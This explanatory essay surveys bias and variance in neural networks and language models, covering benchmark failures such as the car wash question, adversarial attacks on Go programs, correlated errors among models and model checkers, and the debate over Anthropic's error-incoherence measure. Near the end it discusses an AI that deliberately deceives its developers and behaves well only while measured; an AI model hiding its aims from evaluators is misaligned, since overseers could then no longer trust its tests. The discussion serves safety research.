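If evolution has been training the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, children may not be efficient learners. They would resemble a pretrained model that needs only a little further training. Some neural circuits seem to be built in. For instance, the retina, which processes images before they reach the brain, has largely fixed wiring.

*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, another LessWrong discussion, objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store at most 750 megabytes at two bits each. By a loose estimate that Gwern cites, the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion weights. Storing one byte for each would take more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity. The discussion concludes that about 99.9% of what people know, measured by the strength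 of their synapses, comes from their own lives, and that evolution is more like designing a network's architecture than pretraining it.

The storage argument is convincing against the idea that children inherit anything like the contents of a text corpus, but it doesn't settle how much the things they do inherit help. Convolution takes only a few lines of code, yet it gave networks a clear lead even when the training set had 9 million images. A short genome could likewise contain a few assumptions that save an enormous amount of data. So Geman's group may be right about brains, even though engineers have found that enough data can make up for much of the missing structure in machines.

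Brains may not be much better learners than networks in every respect. Gwern argues that networks do about as well as animals in narrow comparisons, where both learn the same thing from similar data. One example is a study in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a transformer. If Gwern is right, the question is why people generalise so broadly from what they learn.

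### A speculative reversal of the dilemma

Gwern's explanation is that language models minimise variance while human brains minimise bias. Gwern began the essay in 2024 and rates its thesis "unlikely".

The idea starts from grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic may memorise its examples and fail on new ones, then begin to get the new ones right after much more training. Gwern suggests that ordinary language models stop at the equivalent of the first stage, quickly finding a solution that relies on memory and statistical shortcuts and works on familiar cases but not on hard ones. On this account, a brain has vastly more connections than it needs for its data and learns in large, disruptive steps. These steps keep disrupting memorised solutions until the brain finds a general rule, but as a result it has a bad memory and loses most early childhood memories.

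This reverses the 1992 view that brains learn quickly because they have strong biases of the right kind. Part of the disagreement is over the word "bias", which Gwern uses to mean error on hard or unfamiliar problems, and a brain with the right assumptions would make few such errors. But if brains accepted high variance in exchange for low bias, people who had heard different samples of speech should end up with quite different grammars. In fact, children in the same community hear different sentences and still learn broadly the same language.

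Increasing model size alone is unlikely to close the data gap with children, which is at least a thousandfold. *Scaling hypothesis 2* points out that under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. For a model that starts with the best balance of size and data, the law's two sets of constants give a reduction of 7 to 9 times. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated for regularisation and ensembles is also far too small to close the gap.

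Those results come from conventional training, but Gwern's proposal depends on a different kind. The suggested test is to train models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps, repeatedly raising and lowering the step size, and then try them on arithmetic, small images and inputs designed to fool them. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, takes the essay seriously because Gwern recognised the potential of large language models unusually early. That record may be a reason to run the test, but it isn't evidence of how the test would turn out.

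## Success on hard problems and failure on simple ones

Geman and colleagues named tasks that they thought a general-purpose network could not learn from examples. Networks now transcribe speech, read old handwriting and recognise objects in cluttered photographs, and they have solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. Yet in 2026 many leading language models advised people to walk to a car wash and leave the car at home. These results bear on the 1992 claim that interesting tasks demand extrapolation, because they show how far networks can generalise from their examples and where they go wrong.

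### Speech, handwriting and objects in real scenes

In 1992, networks could identify isolated phonemes, the single sounds that make up words. Geman and colleagues accepted that a network could in theory learn to recognise continuous speech from scratch, given enough examples, but they doubted that anyone could collect that many.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a transformer trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. Whisper was about as accurate on audiobook recordings as a network trained only on such recordings, and it made less than half as many errors as that network on other kinds of speech, presumably because its training data included more speech of those kinds. By 2025, the best open model on Hugging Face's speech recognition leaderboard got about 5.6% of words wrong, averaged over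 eight collections that include meetings and company earnings calls.

The summary of the 1992 paper also rules out learning "generic object recognition in real scenes", with its changes of orientation, lighting, texture and background. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a test of almost exactly this. They paid people to photograph household objects at home from odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its side. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on these pictures, which at the time looked like good evidence for the 1992 claim. Three years later, Google's CoCa network, trained on several billion labelled or captioned images, identified 82.7% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly without training on any of them.

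The same has happened with handwriting. In late 2025, the historian Mark Humphries reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got fewer than 1% of characters wrong in a set of old English documents, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The 1992 task, by contrast, used single characters, so a model could not guess an unclear letter from the words around it, as it can with a page of text. That task also allowed no errors, a standard that none of these systems meets.

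Still, the practical prediction was wrong for all three tasks. Most of what Geman and colleagues thought would require careful design came from broader training data.

### Two results in mathematics

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better and conjectured that none does much better, meaning that the number of pairs stays below *n* raised to any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01, once *n* is large enough.

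*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The training text could not have contained this proof, because nobody had found it before.

The other result comes from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. OpenAI rounds this to 98%.

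A learner that only looks for a similar stored example could not do these things. Geman and colleagues were therefore right that hard tasks require "nontrivial generalization", but wrong to conclude that someone would have to "prewire the important generalizations". Nobody had prewired the steps of the disproof, which were unknown at the time. The model presumably combined techniques that other mathematicians had written about. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because software can often check the answers, and reinforcement learning can then reward the correct ones.

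### Simple questions that earlier models failed

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the time on versions of this question, and most of them usually got it wrong. A typical mistake was to repeat the number of sisters given in the question. GPT-4o did best, answering about 65% correctly. For some models, the success rate changed greatly when only the numbers of brothers and sisters changed, though the reasoning required was identical.

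The first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did much better on the original question. They were still uneven on harder family puzzles of the same type.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell for every model, though only barely for GPT-4o. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%, and by about 17% for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

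Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that many of the declines from changed names and numbers were small enough to be chance. They have a point, since a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about two percentage points on 100 questions, so a drop of less than one point could easily be chance. They also noted that some of the new numbers were larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Neither objection explains why accuracy fell when irrelevant clauses were added. One could argue in the models' defense that exam questions seldom mention a fact for no reason, so a reader might assume that small kiwis don't count. To judge that defense, it would help to know how many people make the same mistake.

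Some supposed failures also come from flawed questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) removed questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer from 15 popular benchmarks. Leading models still made some elementary mistakes on the remaining questions.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offered the best explanation of such failures. The group reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do best when the task and the correct answer are both common in text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

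A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the correct answer is an odd sentence, and the model's imperfect decoding of the letters favours it over an ordinary one by 100 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text, the combined odds favour the ordinary sentence by 10 to 1. The model would then choose the ordinary sentence, which is usually a sensible guess but is wrong in this case.

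In a follow-up, the same group found that o1 was much better at the cipher, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the message was, ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. All these scores come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are evidence of how language models can fail but little evidence of which questions current models get wrong.

### Walking to the car wash

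A newer question spread online in early 2026. The user wants to wash a car, mentions that the car wash is only 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question as a forced choice between walking and driving. According to the summary *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, only 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive on the first run, and only five of those did so consistently over ten more runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 always said to walk. Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said to drive. People therefore did better than most of the models, but the question is less trivial than the jokes about it suggested.

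*The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. It measured how strongly each of seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" as its final word. Six of them preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question, with average preferences ranging from about 9:1 to nearly 1,000,000:1. Across three scenarios of this type, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

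The study then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but driving to the car wash is right at every distance. Distance should therefore make no difference to the car wash answer, but it did for every model. Mentioning the car wash lowered the preference for walking by roughly the same amount in log-odds at every distance.

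Suppose a model's log-odds for walking rather than driving to a nearby coffee shop are 8, and changing the destination to a car wash subtracts 5. The log-odds are then 3, so the odds still favour walking by about 20 to 1. The need for a car lowers the odds of walking, but the model adds it to the distance as one more consideration when it should determine the answer by itself. Adding up considerations works for most errands, so this error is usually harmless.

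The set-up was harsh, because it measured the answer immediately after the question, with no room for reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested how much the instructions matter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts per condition:

| What the prompt added to the question | Answers that said to drive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model | 0% |
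| Facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to work through situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The facts and the instruction | 95% |
| All of these | 100% |

The instruction makes the model state the goal before it recommends anything. The model evidently already had the information it needed, since the prompt did not have to state that a car wash requires a car. More training text about car washes might therefore help less than a better way of using the information the model already has.

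However, this remedy can fail inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when given the same instruction on its own. When the instruction was inside longer prompts like those companies use in real products, the model answered correctly in 30% of attempts with one prompt and 0% with another.

Sceptics took the failures as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent, but IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* disputes this. The usual defence is that the wording is unfair, because nobody would ask the question in earnest and it doesn't say where the car is. When one critic added that the dirty car was parked in the driveway, two Claude models that had always failed got it right. That trial was very small, though, and in Jo's larger one, adding parking details and other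 facts about the user fixed only 30% of the answers. Ambiguity may explain some of the failures but probably not most of them.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek still recommending a walk. One reply describes the question as "trickier than it sounds" before getting it wrong. These tests all used models from July 2026 or earlier, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would make the same mistake.

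### Failures that did not last

Several tests that once showed a clear human advantage no longer do. SimpleBench is a set of everyday reasoning puzzles and trick questions. Its creator, Philip from the channel AI Explained, said in an early description that people could score over 90% while leading models scored less than 50%. According to Epoch AI, the current format has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times.

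The human score on SimpleBench later settled at 83.7%, compared with 41.7% for o1-preview. An updated SimpleBench leaderboard then showed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists Claude Fable at 81.9%. By 21 November 2026, the site had crossed out its claim that people outperform every model.

Even the last gap was too small to mean much. With 213 questions, a score near 82% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and the human figure comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. The best models now seem to match people on SimpleBench, but the human sample is too small to support a stronger claim.

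Models made faster progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. This makes it a more direct test of how a model handles something new. R&D World reports that people could solve every game, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard version, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves, while the other version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard set-up, the model therefore lost more than a third of the available score for a reason unrelated to understanding the games. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

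Concluding from the launch scores that networks can't cope with unfamiliar problems would have been a serious mistake. ARC Prize says Astra turns each new environment into a compact set of logical rules. Geman and colleagues thought that extending a pattern smoothly or simply would usually not be enough. A short set of rules is also simple, but much more useful than a smooth curve.

### Humanity's First Exam

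The best current evidence of failure on simple problems comes from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts in November 2026. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The top five models got 96 to 98% of individual attempts right. The prompts come in families of four, each with a seed question and three variations in such things as wording, objects or layout. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Whether the same prompts fail every time is a separate question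 about bias and variance.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for easy questions that models get wrong, so their test is not a fair sample of easy questions. They started with model mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if it had "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. The error rate on ordinary easy questions is surely much lower than 2 to 4%. The result does show that the newest models still fail in this way, and that finding many such failures takes a deliberate search.

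Few of the questions resemble the car wash question. Only four of the 136 families cover commonsense and physical reasoning, while 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

The weakest area is close to what the 1992 paper called object recognition in real scenes, even though networks now recognise the objects very well. The problem seems to be the number of possible combinations. Ten mugs, each with or without steam, can form 1,024 patterns, even if their positions and the lighting stay the same. No collection of photographs will contain them all, so the model has to check each mug and count, which people do without thinking of it as extrapolation.

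### How a nearly perfect model can always be wrong

Like the average loss, an average error rate can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of question. If one question in a million is of that kind, a model that gets all of them wrong adds only one millionth to its average error rate.

Suppose people ask a million questions about whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby. The right answer is to walk in all but one, which is about getting the car washed, so the right answer is to drive. A model that uses only the distance is right 99.9999% of the time but always gets the car wash question wrong. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions has only a 1% chance of including that question.

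A model's average error rate depends on what people ask. If the car wash question goes viral and comes to make up one in a thousand questions, the same model's error rate rises a thousandfold, to 0.1%. Benchmarks of trick questions consist almost entirely of such cases, so a model can score low on one and still perform excellently in ordinary use.

Text that makes up only one token in a million would still amount to 33 million tokens in a corpus the size of DeepSeek's. A network could learn a lot from that many, but predicting them correctly barely lowers the training loss, and a much more common pattern may push the network toward the wrong predictions. One in a million is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often problems like the car wash problem appear in training text.

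By the consistency theorems, a suitable learner will eventually get even rare cases right, as long as they sometimes occur, but it may need an impractical amount of data. In this narrower form, the 1992 dilemma applies to trillion-token corpora as much as to 200 digits, because some kinds of cases will always be too rare in the corpus for a learner to get right.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

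Reizinger and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument. In their experiment with strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, three models had the same minimal test loss but behaved differently on openings that never occur in training. They also proved a result about openings that occur very rarely in training.

The proof concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. It starts from an idealised source of text, for which earlier work had shown that a perfect predictor learns tasks this way. Reizinger and colleagues then build a second predictor that matches the perfect one except on a few sequences that end in a set of worked examples and a new question. On those sequences, the second predictor swaps the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up.

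Long sequences of this kind are so improbable that the swap has almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose they make up one case in a million, and the right answer has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 40%. Swapping the two adds 0.081 to the loss on those cases but only 0.00000008 to the average, which is too small to detect with any scaling law. Yet if both predictors always give their most probable answer, the swap reduces accuracy on these prompts from 100% to 0%.

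Reizinger and colleagues constructed the second predictor by hand, so this does not show that real training produces it. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, but the researchers argue that low loss can't explain this ability, since a model without it could have practically the same loss. Something else must lead training to one solution rather than the other, such as the network's design or the way training adjusts its weights.

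Their string experiment also supports this. Trained networks often completed the forbidden openings with equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, although nothing in the loss rewarded it. An untrained network never did. Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025) reports that most of the network designs in later tests also followed the remaining rule after a string had broken the other. None of those designs includes anything intended to produce this behavior.

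So networks have biases about how to extrapolate, as any flexible learner must, and these don't always match human ideas of what is simple. In the same tests, transformers learned strings of equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s as easily as strings with only *a*'s and *b*'s, although linguists' standard ranking puts the first kind in a harder class. They struggled with some languages from the easiest class. If a network's order of difficulty differs from ours, we shouldn't be surprised that one model can disprove a conjecture of Erdős while another tells someone to walk to the car wash.

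### Superhuman Go programs and a simple trap

The board game Go is a clearer example, because failures can't be blamed on an ambiguous question. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself, and it plays far better than any human when given enough computing time per move.

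Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. Its main strategy is to let KataGo enclose a small group of stones in a ring and then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

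People can use the attack as well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. The attack also worked to some extent against other Go programs trained in a similar way.

The likely explanation for this is that strong programs seldom build such rings when they play each other, so the positions are rare in training. A general lack of data can't be the cause, because self-play supplies as many games as the computers have time for. More games of the same kind would add very few of these positions.

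KataGo's developers tried the obvious repair, adding the missing positions to the training data, and it helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired program, and these attackers won 91% of their games. The group also tried many rounds of training in which the defender and the attacker took turns improving, but a newly trained attacker still won 81% of the time.

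Their third attempt replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution's built-in focus on small patches of the board was responsible. New attackers beat that version in 78% of games, so convolution can't be the only cause.

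## Whether the remaining errors are systematic or random

In Wunderlich's car wash test, GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1 was always wrong. Taking the most common of several answers would usually correct GPT-5's errors, but it wouldn't help with GPT-5.1, which would repeat its mistake.

That test classifies GPT-5's errors as variance and GPT-5.1's as bias. But the labels depend on what the researcher varies, because a second GPT-5.1 trained from different starting weights might have produced the answer "drive".

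### Three sources of variation

Researchers can vary three things:

- **The corpus.** They collect a different sample of text from the same sources and train a new model on it. This is the 1992 kind of variance.
- **The training run.** They keep the corpus and change the starting weights or the order of the text. The ensembles trained on limited text averaged out this variation.
- **The answer.** They ask one trained model the same question repeatedly, which requires no further training.

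Because a second corpus requires a second pretraining run, researchers have almost never measured the 1992 kind of variance in large models.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, come closest to testing whether the remaining errors are systematic or random. They drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web collections and trained a model with 400 million weights on each sample. Models trained on samples from the same collection differed little in accuracy.

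That is reassuring about average scores, but two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) compares the outputs of image generators directly. Networks trained on non-overlapping sets of 100,000 photographs of faces produced nearly identical new faces when they started from the same random noise. The variance due to the training set had almost disappeared, although some pairs of faces still differed. The number of images needed depends on the network and the kind of picture, so the result doesn't indicate how much text a language model would need.

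### Separate training runs on the same text

For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues assembled fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All fifty used the Pile, a collection of English text with 300 billion tokens. The runs at each size differed in their starting weights and in how the program shuffled the documents and packed them into training sequences.

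Accuracy varied little from run to run, except for two runs at the largest size. These were also the only two in which the training loss spiked.

The individual answers were much less stable. The group measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to roughly 62% of the questions. Each run therefore had many mistakes of its own, which a researcher who sampled answers from only one run could have taken for bias.

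These were weak models, and more accurate models can't disagree as often. Two models that each get 95% of the questions right must agree on at least 90% of them.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five of the runs at each size token by token. Early in training, the models predict little more than how common each word is, and the runs are very similar. They diverge sharply once they start to use context. The larger models then slowly become more alike again, but the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

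The loss fell throughout, so for part of training the runs were getting better while growing less alike.

The runs came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", but they were further apart on rare words at the end of training than at the start. So even models trained on the same text vary in rare cases, and a low average loss can hide this variation.

It is unclear how much of this applies to today's largest models. The biggest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten models with 7 billion weights each. DeepSeek's larger model has more than 200 times as many weights as each of those.

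### Mistakes that different models share

If errors were mostly accidents of training, models from different companies should make different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

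More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. On the first leaderboard, agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher if they had the same developer, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 exam problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular of the nine wrong answers. The actual share ranged fairly evenly across the problems, from about 23% to 100%.

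A shared error behaves like bias because averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose 70% of the models developers might build would choose the same wrong answer to a question. Adding models to a majority vote then makes that answer more likely to win. It wins 78% of the time with three models chosen at random, and 90% of the time with nine.

The same limit applies to numerical predictions. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *K* models has an error variance of

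*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

Adding models shrinks the second part but not the first. With a correlation of 0.44, averaging nine models lowers the variance from 1 to 0.50, as much as averaging two independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would leave 0.44. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a similar measurement, in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

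These errors may not be bias, for two reasons. First, some may not be errors at all, since a mistake in the answer key would make good models agree on a "wrong" answer. That could also help explain why the most accurate models agree most. Second, developers train on much of the same web text. If that text happens to contain a misleading passage or lack a useful one, all the models may make the same mistake, even though a fresh sample of text would have prevented it. Comparing existing models can't distinguish such accidents from bias in the 1992 sense.

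Gorbett and colleagues studied a practical consequence. Companies often have one language model check another's work, and a check is useless if both make the same mistake. If two models accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, they accept the same false claim at the rate

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%, so a more accurate checker helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

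The group found much the same with 15 open models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell but the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Even a perfect method of choosing among several models' answers fails when none of them is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happens across 67 leading models. On open-ended mathematics and code, there were some problems that all 67 models got wrong, and more of them than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was almost always right. That may partly reflect lucky guesses, because 67 models guessing independently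 among four options would all miss less than once in 100 million questions.

### Variation in one model's answers

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a single model's error comes from inconsistency. Their metric, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On the exams, each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples.

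The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, in software repair, with the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the group also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer half had about the same accuracy as the shorter half but much higher error-incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the group calls this trend "noisy". In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

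When the group averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts.

A common fear in AI safety is that a very capable AI will competently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Such failures would be consistent, and therefore bias. Hägele and colleagues argue that if failures on long and difficult tasks are mostly variance, they may look more like industrial accidents. The group's example, quoted in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. The group adds that bias could still dominate if developers train a model on the wrong objective, so they want more research on preventing that mistake.

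RobertM, whose critical forum post quotes the example, objects to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence above 99.9%, even though it almost always does what it is aiming to do. A member of the research team agreed in the comments that the name had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated the safety implications.

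Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, defended the measure, saying that it describes what a model's failures look like, which is separate from how often they occur. Sohl-Dickstein calls the measure's link with model size complex but its link with task length "extremely robust".

The two also disagree about an AI that deliberately deceives its developers. Sohl-Dickstein says that its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. RobertM had told another commenter that such an AI might look inconsistent, but friendly, for as long as anyone was measuring it. RobertM's point is stronger, because exams and software repairs give a deceptive model little reason to reveal its aim. Low bias on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

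### How the formula treats a model that is usually right

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues made a more technical objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. In the comparisons of model size, each answer is a single letter. The formula assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest, then averages the logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so the program replaces it with 10⁻¹², whose natural logarithm is −27.6.

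Suppose a model answers a question nine times, giving the correct answer, A, eight times and B once. The average log probability is −3.1 for A and −24.6 for B. When the program turns these back into probabilities and rescales them, A gets practically 100%. The bias of this "average prediction" is therefore zero, and the one wrong answer makes the error-incoherence 1.

If the model instead gives A once and B eight times, the average prediction is practically 100% for B. The total error is 24.6, of which 21.5 is bias and 3.1 is variance, so the error-incoherence is only 0.125. Graham and colleagues ran these and two other invented cases through the original program, which gave the shares in the last column:

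| Nine answers (A is correct) | Total error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 3.07 | 0.00 | 3.07 | 1.000 |
| A once, B eight times | 24.56 | 21.49 | 3.07 | 0.125 |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 15.35 | 0.05 | 15.30 | 0.997 |
| A, B and C three times each | 18.42 | 1.10 | 17.32 | 0.940 |

By this measure, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine is more incoherent than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options.

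Hägele and colleagues report similar results with a formula based on squared error, but that formula has a milder version of the same problem. If a model always gives either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer, the variance share equals the proportion of correct answers. The share is 0.89 for a model that is right eight times out of nine and 0.11 for a model that is right one time out of nine.

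The effect carries over to whole tests. Over many questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's commonest answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions ten times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered wrongly | 40 | 5 |
| Questions answered correctly 7 times out of 10 | 20 | 10 |
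| Questions always answered correctly | 40 | 85 |
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 460 | 80 |
| Answers that depart from the commonest one | 60 | 30 |
| Error-incoherence | 13% | 38% |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the smaller one, but it also makes far fewer consistent mistakes. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from inconsistent answers, is therefore almost three times as high.

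Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to three families of open models on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. The measures were how widely a model's answers spread, how often two of its answers disagree, how often it departs from its most common answer, and how often it misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three.

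The two sets of results are compatible. Hägele's group also found that variance falls as models grow, but on the hardest questions it falls more slowly than bias, so it makes up a growing share of the error. That share is a reasonable estimate of how much of the error repeated sampling would fix. When a model's most common answer is right, taking a vote among its answers corrects the wrong ones, so it makes sense to count those errors as variance. But the share is a poor measure of how erratic a model is, so its rise doesn't mean that larger models behave less consistently.

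The artefact cannot explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length, because it raises error-incoherence when accuracy is high, and the questions that needed the most reasoning had lower accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests a different explanation. On some questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support all of them. The questions themselves would then make longer answers vary more, whatever model was answering. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question does not rule this out.

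### Contradictions on clear questions

Graham's group also argues that a perfectly coherent model can give conflicting answers, because it may read an ambiguous question in two ways or have no preference and pick arbitrarily. In an earlier study the group cites, GPT-4o had to choose between people of different nationalities. When researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

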